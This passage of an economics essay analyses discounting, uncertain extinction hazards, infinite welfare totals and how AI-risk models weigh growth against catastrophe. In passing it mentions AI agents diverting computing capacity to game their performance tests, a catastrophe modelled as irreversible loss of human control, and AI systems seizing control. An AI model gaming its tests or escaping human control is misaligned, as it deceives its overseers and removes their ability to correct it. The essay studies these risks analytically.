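The last column explains the difference. Dangerous worlds tend to end early, so a world that lasts 10,000 years is probably one where the hazard was low all along. An analyst today should therefore discount distant welfare at a falling rate, even though the hazard in each possible world is constant.

The expected duration of humanity is the integral of S(t) over all future time. For large t, S(t) is close to 1/(at), and the integral of 1/t grows without limit, so the expected duration is infinite. Extinction is still certain eventually, because S(t) approaches zero. Averaging 1/m, the expected duration at each hazard, gives the same result. Hazards between 0.01% and 0.1% contribute about 1,150 years to the average, hazards between 0.001% and 0.01% contribute another 1,150, and each further tenfold range toward zero adds the same amount.

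The expected duration diverges very slowly, and a small minimum hazard is enough to make it finite. If natural disasters set a minimum hazard of 1 in 870,000, the expected duration is about 3,700 years, only a few times the 1,000 years for a known hazard of 0.1%. If the hazard is between 0.01% and 0.19%, the expected duration is about 1,640 years.

The result also depends on how likely the analyst thinks the very lowest hazards are. Brody and Hughston average discount rates over a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape near zero depends on a parameter λ. Applied to a hazard with an average of L, their formula gives

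S(t) = [1 / (1 + Lt/λ)]^λ.

The expected duration is infinite if λ is one or less. At λ = 2, hazards close to zero are less likely, and the expected duration is 2/L, where L is the average annual hazard. For an average of 0.1%, that is 2,000 years. Analysts cannot determine the right λ for human-made risks from any record of past extinctions, so whether the expected duration is finite may depend only on their choice of curve.

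Brody and Hughston also prove that, for any uncertain positive rate R, the average of the discount factor e^(−Rt) equals the probability that some random date falls after t. Experts who disagree about a constant hazard can therefore average their discount factors and use the result as the survival curve for a single uncertain end date.

### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

The falling rate is an example of the result that Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, derived for interest rates. Suppose the possible rates are r₁, r₂ and so on, from lowest to highest, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The average weight on a loss at time t is

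p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + … = e^(−r₁t) · [p₁ + p₂e^(−(r₂ − r₁)t) + …].

Inside the brackets, every term after the first shrinks to zero, so the average weight approaches p₁e^(−r₁t) and then falls at the rate r₁. The probability p₁ affects how soon this happens, but not the rate. If the rate has a 99% chance of being 5% and a 1% chance of being 1%, the lower rate accounts for more than half of the average weight after 115 years.

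The same reasoning applies to hazards. If an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the hazard is exactly zero, the survival probability never falls below 1%, and the welfare at stake is again infinite when ρ is zero.

The result holds only if the uncertainty persists, as *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) makes explicit. If the rate were redrawn at random every year, with even odds of 1% or 5%, high and low draws would largely cancel out and the effective rate would stay at 2.98% forever. With long-lasting uncertainty, the effective rate falls toward 1%. This is the reasoning behind declining discount-rate schedules, which Britain and France use, according to *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2014). Uncertainty about a constant hazard is as persistent as uncertainty can be, but uncertainty about a hazard that depends on each new government might be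 much less persistent.

For losses measured in money, an unlikely low rate can matter even more. Return to the yearly expected loss of $10 billion that grows by 2% a year, with no extinction risk. If the discount rate is 5%, the total is $333 billion. Now add a 1% chance that the rate is 1.9%, just below the growth rate. That possibility contributes about $172 billion over the first 1,000 years and $2,200 trillion over the first 10,000, even after multiplying by its 1% probability. In general, the expected total is

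p₁ · A/(r₁ − g) + p₂ · A/(r₂ − g) + …,

as long as every rate is above g. If any rate with a positive probability is at or below g, its own total is infinite, and so is the average. Extinction risk relaxes the condition slightly, since each rate then needs to exceed only g − m.

This calculation can mislead if the discount rate is uncertain because growth is. Hammitt (2025), in *Discounting over long periods*, explains that the discount factor and the future value then both depend on growth, so an analyst must multiply them within each scenario before averaging. Suppose growth is either 1% or 3%, with even odds, θ is 1.5 and ρ is zero. The Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 1.5% and 4.5%. Averaging the discount factors and the damage separately produces an infinite total, because over long horizons it combines the 1.5% discount rate with 3% growth, a pairing that occurs in neither scenario.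 The total is $2 trillion if growth is slow and $667 billion if it is fast, so the correct average is about $1.3 trillion.

The total really is infinite when the low discount rate has another source, such as a chance that θ is one or less while ρ is zero. Uncertainty about ρ can also make the total infinite for losses that don't shrink as people get richer. In a book chapter, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman finds that the expected harm approaches infinity if there is even an infinitesimal probability that ρ is close to zero.

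Uncertainty about the hazard matters most in these borderline cases. If θ is one and ρ is zero, growth cancels out and only the hazard, m, limits the total for the $10 billion loss. A known hazard of 0.1% gives a total of $10 trillion. If the hazard could be anything from zero to 0.2%, the total is infinite. Ruling out hazards below 1 in 870,000 reduces it to about $37 trillion.

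## How models of AI risk have handled time preference

An infinite total is less of a problem when it multiplies both sides of a comparison, because it cancels. This happens in the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where Jones weighs faster growth against a chance of extinction. Society uses an advanced AI for T years, during which consumption per person grows at the rate g and humanity faces an extinction hazard of m a year. (Jones writes γ for θ and δ for m.) To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, N people then consume the same amount every year forever.

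### Why ρ cancels

A constant yearly welfare of u for N people, discounted at ρ, adds up to N · u/ρ. Expected welfare is therefore

e^(−mT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI use brings an extra chance m of losing everything, which costs m · (N/ρ) · u(c). It also raises everyone's consumption by the fraction g forever, which is worth g · (N/ρ) · u′(c) · c. Society should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by N/ρ leaves

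u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g/m.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the average American today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly hazard, the right side is 10. Society should therefore keep using the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before that value reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. At θ = 2, the value reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is about 4%. If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, g/m is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, even with log utility.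 Jones says he made up both hazards to illustrate the trade-off.

The rate of pure time preference has no effect on any of these answers. A lower ρ makes the future more valuable, which raises the loss from extinction and the gain from growth by the same proportion. Counting only the next 1,000 years, or the next million, without discounting would replace 1/ρ with that number of years and give the same stopping date. The answers therefore stay the same as ρ approaches zero, even though total welfare becomes infinite. Ord has generalized this result.

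The cancellation depends on consumption staying flat once AI use ends. Suppose that it goes on growing by 2% a year instead, as it might have done without AI. With log utility, the welfare of each person's place in the future is then u(c)/ρ + 0.02/ρ², and the stopping condition becomes

u(c) + 0.02/ρ = g/m.

If the rate of time preference (ρ) is 5%, society should use the AI for 36 years and accept a 30% chance of extinction. At 1%, it should stop after 20 years, which carries an 18% chance of extinction. At 0.5% or less, it shouldn't use the AI at all. Ordinary growth increases what extinction would destroy. With log utility, it doesn't increase the value of AI's extra growth, because doubling consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. A patient planner gives ordinary growth more weight and so takes less risk.

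Jones must also assume that AI leaves birth and death rates unchanged, because otherwise it would change the effective discount rate on only one side of the comparison. He drops both assumptions in his second model.

### Longer lives and infinite consumption

In this model, adopting AI brings a single, immediate chance of extinction. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With AI, growth is either 10% a year or infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI might also cut the yearly chance of individual death, μ, from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

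Jones counts total welfare, so population growth matters. With a birth rate of b, the number of people grows at b − μ, and the effective discount rate on total welfare is

k = ρ − b + μ.

He sets k to 2% in the world without AI. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is total welfare without AI and W_A is total welfare when AI goes well.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
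|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At θ = 2, infinite consumption is only slightly better than 10% growth, because the welfare from a year of life is already six sevenths of its ceiling. When θ is one or less, welfare has no ceiling, and a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and points out that many economists prefer values of θ above one.

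Here ρ no longer cancels. For a singularity at θ = 2 that leaves death rates alone, the highest acceptable risk is

(1/7) · k / (k + 2%).

This is 7.1% when k is 2%, 1.3% when k is 0.2%, and zero when k is zero. Ordinary growth would also bring people close to the ceiling eventually, so AI can only get them there sooner. The gain from getting there sooner is limited, but the value of the future at risk keeps growing without bound as k falls.

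If AI lengthens lives, the effect of patience on acceptable risk reverses. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, which makes k 0.55% without AI. If AI doesn't affect death rates, the acceptable risk in a singularity is 3.1% at θ = 2. If AI halves death rates, k falls to 0.05%, but only in the world with AI. The future in that world is then worth about 11 times as much as the future without AI, and the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

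That 91% results more from population growth than from a low discount rate. The birth rate stays fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones addresses this with another example, in which the world lasts 10,000 years and has 1 million births a year. Halving the death rate doubles the population from 100 million to 200 million, and with no discounting the acceptable risk is about 50%. But if births fell enough to keep the population constant, longer lives would add nothing to total welfare in this model, because it counts only how many people are alive at each date and how much they consume. A lower discount rate would then reduce the acceptable risk toward zero again.

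### When an infinite total decides the answer

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* contains a wider range of cases. Growiec and Prettner compare futures with and without transformative AI (TAI), which could do every economically valuable task better than people. If such an AI never takes over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and welfare is

W₀ = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀e^(0.0175t)) dt.

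If it takes over and remains safe, consumption grows at a rate g_A of between 5% and 40%:

W_A = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀e^(g_A·t)) dt.

If AI is certain to cause extinction at some date T, the second integral stops at T instead of running forever. Growiec and Prettner call the resulting total W_B.

Each case is calculated with the rate of pure time preference, ρ, set at 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5% a year. A constant extinction hazard acts like extra time preference, so someone with zero pure time preference who expects a background hazard of 0.2% a year can use the 0.2% results.

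When θ is below one, as noted earlier, a total is finite only if

ρ > (1 − θ)g.

At θ = 0.7, the future without TAI has a finite value only if ρ exceeds 0.525%. The future with safe TAI has a finite value only if ρ exceeds 1.5% at 5% growth, 3% at 10% growth, and 6% at 20% growth. Several of the values of ρ are too low to meet these conditions. The next table gives the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction at θ = 0.7, using Growiec and Prettner's labels for the cases without a number.

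| Growth with TAI | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | not defined | TAI | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | not defined | TAI | TAI | 56% |
| 20% or more | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |

In the cells marked "TAI," the future with safe TAI has infinite value and the future without it has finite value, so a planner would prefer any chance of the first to the certainty of the second. At ρ = 1%, the planner would accept a 99.99% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for a 0.01% chance of 5% growth. In the cells marked "not defined," both futures have infinite value, so subtracting or dividing their values gives no defined result.

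A third label, "no TAI," replaces "not defined" at ρ = 0.2% when extinction is certain to come at a known date. The future with TAI is then finite, however rich people become before the end, while the future without it is still infinite. The planner would reject TAI even if extinction were a billion years away. (In the results that combine immediate and delayed extinction, "no TAI" at θ = 2 has a different meaning. One of the two risks is fixed there, and it is already more than the planner would accept.)

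These answers come from the assumption that the same growth rate lasts forever. At 20% growth, the economy would reach Karnofsky's physical limits in less than 900 years, and after that any positive ρ would make every total finite. These labels show which integral diverges, and an analyst who gets one should probably change the growth path before drawing a conclusion about AI.

### Patience can favor or oppose AI

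With θ = 1, every total is finite and the effect of ρ is easier to see. The next table uses 30% growth, and its last column is for a hazard that rises with consumption toward an upper limit.

| ρ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable limit on a rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 30 years | 2.0% a year |
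| 3% | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% a year |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years | 1.1% a year |
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years | 0.4% a year |

A more patient planner, with a lower ρ, accepts a much larger chance of immediate extinction but requires later dangers to be smaller or further away. If humanity survives an immediate gamble, it gets 30% growth forever, and a lower ρ gives more weight to the distant years when people are richest. As ρ approaches zero, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction approaches 1 − 1.75/30, or 94%. If extinction comes at a later date, only the future without TAI has any years after that date, so giving those years more weight counts against TAI.

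Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would tolerate more immediate risk, but their results support this only when θ is one or less. At θ = 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. As in Jones's singularity, utility has a ceiling, so faster growth offers a limited gain, while the value of the future at risk rises without limit as ρ falls.

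In one passage, they mistakenly give the first of those figures as 0.0028%. Their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and they use 0.28% in their later discussion. Recalculating the integrals gives the same result.

Even 0.28% is very low, and it depends heavily on how they measure consumption. Their results imply that C₀ is about 47,000, apparently today's consumption in dollars a year. Their utility function has no constant ū, so utility is zero when consumption is one, a level they describe as a subsistence minimum. People today would be consuming 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, they would already have more than 99% of the highest possible welfare, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption. At θ = 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption.

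Resetting the constant so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, changes the answers greatly. These figures are for 30% growth and ρ = 3%.

| θ | Acceptable immediate risk, Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with θ above one, a planner would avoid TAI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. That conclusion is too strong with the more usual value of life, because the highest acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 is then 16%, which is within the 10% to 25% range they report for industry leaders' estimates of the risk. The effect of patience is more robust than the size of the acceptable risk. Lowering ρ to 0.2% at the same θ still reduces the limit to 4.3%.

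They also calculate how much of its consumption society would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk. With θ = 1 and an immediate extinction probability P, the share is

1 − e^(−P · (log C₀ + g_A/ρ)).

For a 10% risk, 30% growth and ρ = 3%, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year. The share is 81% at ρ = 5% and more than 99.9999% at ρ = 0.2%. It approaches 100% as ρ approaches zero, because g_A/ρ then grows without limit. But with 30% growth, giving up 87.5% of consumption sets people back by only seven years, and even the payment at ρ = 0.2% sets them back by 54.

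### Models with short horizons

Three models from late 2026 avoid infinite totals by covering a short period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise to cap both the monthly hazard from AI and the delay that safety measures add to AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much faster competing AI labs move than they would under a common rule. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) studies whether firms invest too much in AI agents that may misuse computing capacity.

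| Model | Horizon | What a catastrophe destroys | Discount rate | Result with no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, ceilings and deadlines | Up to 30 months of risk and five years of services | No value assigned | 3% a year, on services | Limits on what a regulator can promise don't change |
| Gan, competing labs | Until the labs reach the final capability level | Every lab's final payoff | 0.25% a month, on the payoff | Racing persists, but the common rule may have no best date |
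| Pinter | Two dates | A fixed share of output | Discount factor of 0.95 in a numerical example | Overinvestment persists |

In the model of ceilings and deadlines, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system would have a hazard about 57 times the proposed ceiling of 4.9% a month. Even if all computing power went to safety research, reducing the hazard by that factor would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the deadline allows 30 months. Whether the regulator can keep its promises on both the ceiling and the deadline depends on these times and hazards, which are not discounted sums.

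The 3% rate affects only the value of the services that customers lose, and it changes that value little, because even a loss five years away keeps 86% of its weight. Under one policy that satisfies both promises, customers lose 13% of five years' services. At the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 2% under that policy, compared with 75% at full speed.

Gan reports these costs and risks separately, without converting one into the other. A rough conversion is possible if losing control is as bad as everyone dying. If the average person has 40 years left and each of those years is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's figures for the United States, cutting the risk of losing control by 73 percentage points is worth about 175 years of consumption. The cost is about eight months of AI services. Counting later generations would widen the gap, so the case for this policy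 doesn't depend on ρ.

The end date matters more. Gan counts the hazard only until AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and assumes the danger then ends. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling, catastrophe would come after about 20 months on average. Someone who expects the danger to last can't rely on such a short horizon, so the analyst still has to decide how much to weight later years.

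In the racing model, three labs receive a payoff only when they reach the final capability level, and only if no catastrophe has happened by then. If H is the total hazard over the period and T the arrival date, the payoff is proportional to

e^(−H) · e^(−rT).

Here r is a firm's discount rate on profits. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers H by at least 0.083. Discounting accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold. Another 0.005 arises because each lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so it needs three times as much safety to justify the same delay. The remaining 0.075 comes from competition for the commercial prize. With r at zero, the first two parts disappear but the third remains, so the labs would race almost as hard. The finding that competition drives the race therefore doesn't depend on the discount rate.

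Under a common rule, the labs no longer gain by beating each other, and they slow down until another month of delay lowers H by only 0.0025, which is the discount rate r. The size of the payoff does not affect how long they delay. Development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. The reduction in H from another month's delay shrinks from 0.0075 at 55 months to 0.0025 at 69 months, and it seems to approach zero without reaching it. If r were zero, the labs would therefore keep postponing development forever, whereas dividing r by ten would add only a little over two years.

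Gan excludes consumers' gains and all losses outside the labs from the payoff. The 3% annual discount rate therefore describes how companies value future profits and is no guide to how much society should care about future people.

Pinter's model has only one future date. AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks such as gaming their performance tests, and more diversion raises the probability q of a loss that hits every firm. If s is the share of output that survives the loss, Y is later output and c₁ is consumption today, household welfare is

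log c₁ + β · (log Y + q · log s).

Pinter writes ρ for s. The discount factor β is the weight on later welfare, so β = 1 means no pure time preference. Each firm ignores how its investment affects wages and q. In the one-sector version, firms therefore invest too much, unless diversion and risk reinforce each other very strongly. In a numerical example, the best amount of AI capacity is 14% below the market level. This result also holds without discounting because β multiplies the private and social benefits of capacity alike, so a different β would change how much firms invest, but they would still invest too much.

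If the same loss could happen every year, the total would depend much more on β. Damage is proportional to output and utility is logarithmic, so growth cancels out and only discounting limits the total. With β at 0.95 a year, a 1% yearly chance of losing half of that year's output adds up to a loss of about 0.13 years of consumption. With β at 0.999 the loss is 6.9 years, and with β at 1 it is infinite. Pinter also has an infinite-horizon version, but leaves open whether firms overinvest in that case. Neither version can represent extinction by setting s to zero, because log s would be minus infinity.

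### Counting only people now alive

Counting only existing people also shortens the horizon, but it gives them a strong reason to build advanced AI soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when people alive today should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. Such an AI might kill them, but it might also cure the diseases and aging they would otherwise die from. He concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

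A simple calculation shows how time preference affects this kind of argument. Suppose people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that they live for another 40 years on average. If all goes well, superintelligence cuts this chance to 0.1%, which gives them another 1,000 years, and each year is as good as before. The discounted value of a life is proportional to 1/(ρ + μ), so the highest acceptable chance of immediate death is

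1 − (ρ + 0.1%) / (ρ + 2.5%).

The highest risk of catastrophe a person would accept is 96% when the rate of time preference, ρ, is zero, 69% when it is 1%, and 44% when it is 3%. An impatient person gives little weight to the extra centuries of life and so accepts less risk to gain them. The total value of the longer life is finite even without discounting because people still die eventually. If superintelligence abolished death, a person with zero time preference would accept any risk short of certainty.

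Time preference has much less influence on the best date. Suppose safety research steadily lowers the chance of catastrophe, P. Waiting another year is worthwhile if P falls during that year by more than

2.5% · (1 − P) − 0.1% − ρP.

When P is 10%, it must fall by 2.15 percentage points if ρ is zero and by 1.85 points if ρ is 3%. The main drawback of waiting is that 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. The timing of safety research can also matter. According to Gan, a later pause can be more valuable than an earlier one in Bostrom's version with several phases.

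A planner who also counts future generations has less reason to hurry, because people born later will replace those who die during the delay and will benefit from superintelligence if it goes well.

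## Comparing policies when totals are infinite

A planner can still choose between policies when their totals are infinite. Suppose one policy gives every generation one unit of welfare forever, and another gives every generation two. Both totals are infinite, but the second policy is better for everybody. The difficulty arises only if the planner adds up each policy's welfare separately and then subtracts one total from the other, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. The planner can avoid this problem by subtracting year by year and then adding up the differences.

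### A policy that costs 1% of income forever

Suppose a safety program costs everyone 1% of their income every year, forever. In return, it lowers a one-off risk that AI causes human extinction this year from 1% to 0.9%. Utility is logarithmic, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the population is constant, and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

With log utility, losing 1% of income does the same harm however rich people are, so the program costs each person about 0.01 units of welfare a year, where one unit is the value of a year's consumption today. A year of life t years from now is worth 6 + 0.02t units. The program raises the chance that people will be there to enjoy it by 0.001, so the benefit in that year is

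0.001 · (6 + 0.02t) = 0.006 + 0.00002t.

This starts below the yearly cost and passes it after 200 years. With pure time preference, the program is worthwhile if

0.006/ρ + 0.00002/ρ² > 0.01/ρ,

which is true only if ρ is below 0.5%. At ρ = 1%, the benefits total 0.8 units and the costs total 1. At 0.1%, the benefits are 26 and the costs 10.

If ρ is zero, the benefits and the costs are both infinite. But the difference between them in year t is 0.00002t − 0.004, and over the first T years the differences add up to

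0.00001T² − 0.004T.

| Years counted | Benefits | Costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,060 | 100 | 960 |

The program catches up after 400 years and stays ahead from then on, so a planner who weights all years equally should adopt it.

That answer depends on growth lasting for centuries. If growth stopped after 100 years, a year of life would never be worth more than 8 units, so the yearly benefit would never exceed 0.008 and the program would fail at every value of ρ. If growth stopped after 300 years, the program would move ahead in year 450. The answer also depends on the curvature of utility. At θ = 2, a 1% loss of income hurts people less as they get richer, so the program passes whenever ρ is below about 3.4%, and without discounting it moves ahead after 50 years.

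### The overtaking criterion

The general version of this comparison is the overtaking criterion, which economists associate with von Weizsäcker (1965), in *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon*. A policy with yearly welfare x₁, x₂, … is better than one with y₁, y₂, … if there is some date T such that

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_t > y₁ + y₂ + … + y_t for every t after T.

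The criterion gives an answer in the cases that Growiec and Prettner labeled "not defined," where the futures with and without transformative AI both have infinite value. Suppose θ = 0.7, ρ = 0.2%, and AI has a 99.99% chance of causing immediate extinction and a 0.01% chance of bringing 5% growth forever. Expected welfare with AI still grows faster than welfare without it, and its running total overtakes the other after about 1,100 years. The criterion therefore favors AI at any risk short of certain extinction. This answer is no more believable than the infinite totals it replaces, because it assumes the same endless growth.

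Some pairs of policies have no ranking. If one gives welfare of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the other gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the first has a higher running total after every odd year and an equal one after every even year, so neither stays ahead. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) describes two other rules for a planner with no time preference. One compares long-run averages. It ranks the alternating policies equally, but it also ignores any benefit that happens only once. The other ranks a policy higher only if it has the higher discounted total at every discount rate close enough to zero, which puts the policy that starts with 1 ahead. Both rules favor the 1% program, which has the higher discounted total at every ρ below 0.5%.

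### A finite horizon that gets longer

A planner can also solve the problem for a fixed number of years, without discounting, and see where the solution goes as the horizon lengthens. Cai and Nitta work through an example in which each period's output is divided between consumption and investment. An investment of k produces k^α in the next period, with α between zero and one, and utility is logarithmic. With j periods still to come, the planner should invest the share

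α · (1 − α^j) / (1 − α^(j+1)).

If α is one third, the planner invests nothing in the final period, 25% of output with one period to come, 31% with two and 32.5% with three. The share approaches one third as the horizon lengthens, so when the horizon is distant, its exact date barely affects how much the planner invests now.

Cai and Nitta prove that the limiting plan is the best one for an endless future, by a version of the overtaking criterion, under two conditions. Total welfare under the finite plans must grow to infinity as the horizon lengthens, and the welfare lost by following the limiting plan instead of each finite one must become negligible relative to that total. Their version compares the ratio of running totals rather than the difference. They treat the two as equivalent, but the ratio is less sensitive, because a plan that wastes a year's output loses only a finite amount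 of welfare and the ratio can still approach one.

Lengthening the horizon can also lead to a bad plan. In Gan's model of competing labs under a common rule with no discounting, the best plan for any finite horizon would be to finish on the last day. The limit of those plans is never to finish, which yields a payoff of zero. Cai and Nitta's theorem does not cover this case, since the labs' payoff is finite.

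### Hyperreal sums

Overtaking ranks policies but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord assigns values to infinite totals, partly so that nobody has to adopt pure time preference just to keep totals finite. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers as well as infinitely large and infinitely small ones.

An endless sequence of real numbers represents each hyperreal number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. To value a future, Ord takes its running totals and treats the whole sequence as a single number. One unit of welfare a year has running totals of 1, 2, 3, …, so it is worth ω. Two units a year are worth 2ω. If the first year is missing, the running totals are 0, 1, 2, … and the value is ω − 1. In continuous time, the integral runs to ω instead of infinity. The 1% program is then worth

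0.00001ω² − 0.004ω,

which is positive and infinite. Without economic growth, it would be worth −0.004ω.

Probabilities work in the usual way, so a 50% chance of ω is worth ω/2. This lets us rank the infinite expected durations from earlier. A 0.001% chance that humanity lasts forever contributes 0.00001ω years. A constant extinction hazard that could be anything from zero to 0.2% a year gives an expected duration of about 500 · log ω years. This is also infinite, but it is smaller than any fixed fraction of ω, so even a tiny chance of permanent safety is worth more.

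Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets are large, and there are many free ultrafilters. With the alternating policies, the difference in running totals is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which equals 1 if the odd positions form a large set and 0 if they don't. If a planner accepts only the rankings that hold for every free ultrafilter, hyperreal sums rank policies exactly as overtaking does.

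Ord lists six difficulties with his method:

- Some totals depend on the ultrafilter. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, so even its sign is unsettled.
- In continuous time, only the running totals at whole-number dates count. If a policy's lead rises and falls within each year but returns to zero every New Year's Day, the method calls it a tie.
- Nothing singles out ω as the right place to stop. The 1% program has a positive value at any infinite stopping point, but the size of that value changes.
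- Stopping at ω/2 would also include every finite year, so a sum that runs to ω seems to include welfare at infinitely distant dates.
- When a quantity becomes infinite at a particular point, the method stops 1/ω short of it, and this distance is also arbitrary. The problem seldom arises when adding up welfare over time.
- The method can add up finite yearly amounts but not infinite ones. A future with ω units every year would naturally be worth ω², but the stream 1, 3, 5, … already has that value and is worse in every year.

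The last problem would matter to a planner who thinks the universe contains infinitely many people at each date. For a choice like the 1% program, most of these difficulties affect the number but not the ranking, and overtaking is a simpler method that gives the same ranking.

### When the discount rate drops out

In some comparisons the planner doesn't need to value the future at all, because its value cancels. Jones's first model has this feature, and Ord, in *Robust longterm comparisons*, shows that it holds much more widely. Let N(t) be the number of people alive at time t, u(t) the welfare of a typical person, and w(t) any discount weight, including one that doesn't fall at a constant rate. The value of the future is

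V = ∫₀^∞ w(t) · N(t) · u(t) · S(t) dt.

Now suppose a risky technology multiplies everyone's welfare by k if humanity survives, which has probability p. Taking the gamble is worth p · k · V, and refusing it is worth V. They are equal when

p = 1/k.

The break-even survival probability doesn't depend on the discount weight, the size of the population or later extinction risk. It is also the same whether the planner cares about total or average welfare. The result has four premises:

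- The technology multiplies welfare by the same factor at every future date.
- The added extinction risk is immediate, and extinction has a value of zero.
- The choice doesn't affect later population or later extinction risk.
- V is finite.

Ord relaxes the last premise in a reply to a commenter who suggested comparing ratios or differences over longer and longer horizons. If humanity survives, the ratio of the two welfare totals is k over any finite horizon, so the result still holds when V is eventually infinite. He also warns that comparing futures date by date can mislead. Suppose one future always has half as many people alive as another, but the same people eventually live in both and have equally good lives. The first future looks worse at every date, even though it is no worse for anyone.

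The formula implies that a technology that makes life ten times better is worth a 90% chance of extinction. Ord finds this less strange on reflection, because calling a life twice as good arguably means that one would accept a 50% chance of death to get it. He also points out that the formula compares taking the gamble with never having the technology. A person dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells it for a dollar. Similarly, developing AI more slowly and carefully may provide the same benefits at a much lower risk.

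The constant-scaling premise is easy to violate. It fails in the version of Jones's model where ordinary growth continues, which is why ρ mattered there. It also fails if AI permanently doubles everyone's consumption in an economy that grows by 2% a year either way. In that second case, with log utility, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 9.8% at ρ = 5%, 8.0% at 1% and 2.6% at 0.1%. At ρ = 0, the overtaking criterion rejects any extinction risk.

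Another commenter objects to giving catastrophe a value of zero. This commenter expects most existential risk to come from AI systems or undesirable groups of people seizing control, rather than from extinction, and suggests that some value might remain even if an AI takeover killed everyone. The formula can allow for this. If a takeover leaves a fraction f of the value that each year would have had without AI, the break-even probability of success becomes

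(1 − f) / (k − f).

For a technology that doubles welfare, this is 50% when f is zero and 33% when f is one half. It is 67% when f is −1, meaning that the takeover is as bad as the future without the technology would be good. The discount weight still cancels, but only if f is constant over time. If a takeover left people comfortable for a century and then killed them, the result would depend on ρ again.

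The same commenter thinks advanced AI could lead to more than 10²⁰ years of experience per calendar year within five years, for example by capturing most of the sun's energy. The choice would then greatly affect the later population, contrary to the result's assumption.

Ord concedes that weighing a delay against a lower extinction risk still depends on the discount rate, and this may be the most important exception for AI policy. Suppose AI would double everyone's otherwise constant welfare but carry a 5% risk of extinction, which waiting would lower to 4%. Waiting is worthwhile for up to about 2 years at ρ = 1%, or 22 years at ρ = 0.1%. At ρ = 0, any finite wait is worthwhile. Many proposals concern how fast to develop AI rather than whether to develop it, so this exception covers much of the practical debate.

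### Limits on treating generations equally

No method can rank every pair of infinite futures and also meet every requirement a planner might want. The proofs concern two requirements. Finite anonymity requires that a future remain equally good if finitely many generations trade places. A Pareto condition requires that a future count as better if some generations gain and none lose. The strong version applies if even one generation gains, the intermediate version if infinitely many do, and the weak version only if every generation does.

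Diamond (1965) began this line of work in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. He showed that a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto cannot be continuous, if the distance between two futures is the largest gap between them in any one period. Continuity means roughly that a small enough change in every period never reverses a strict preference.

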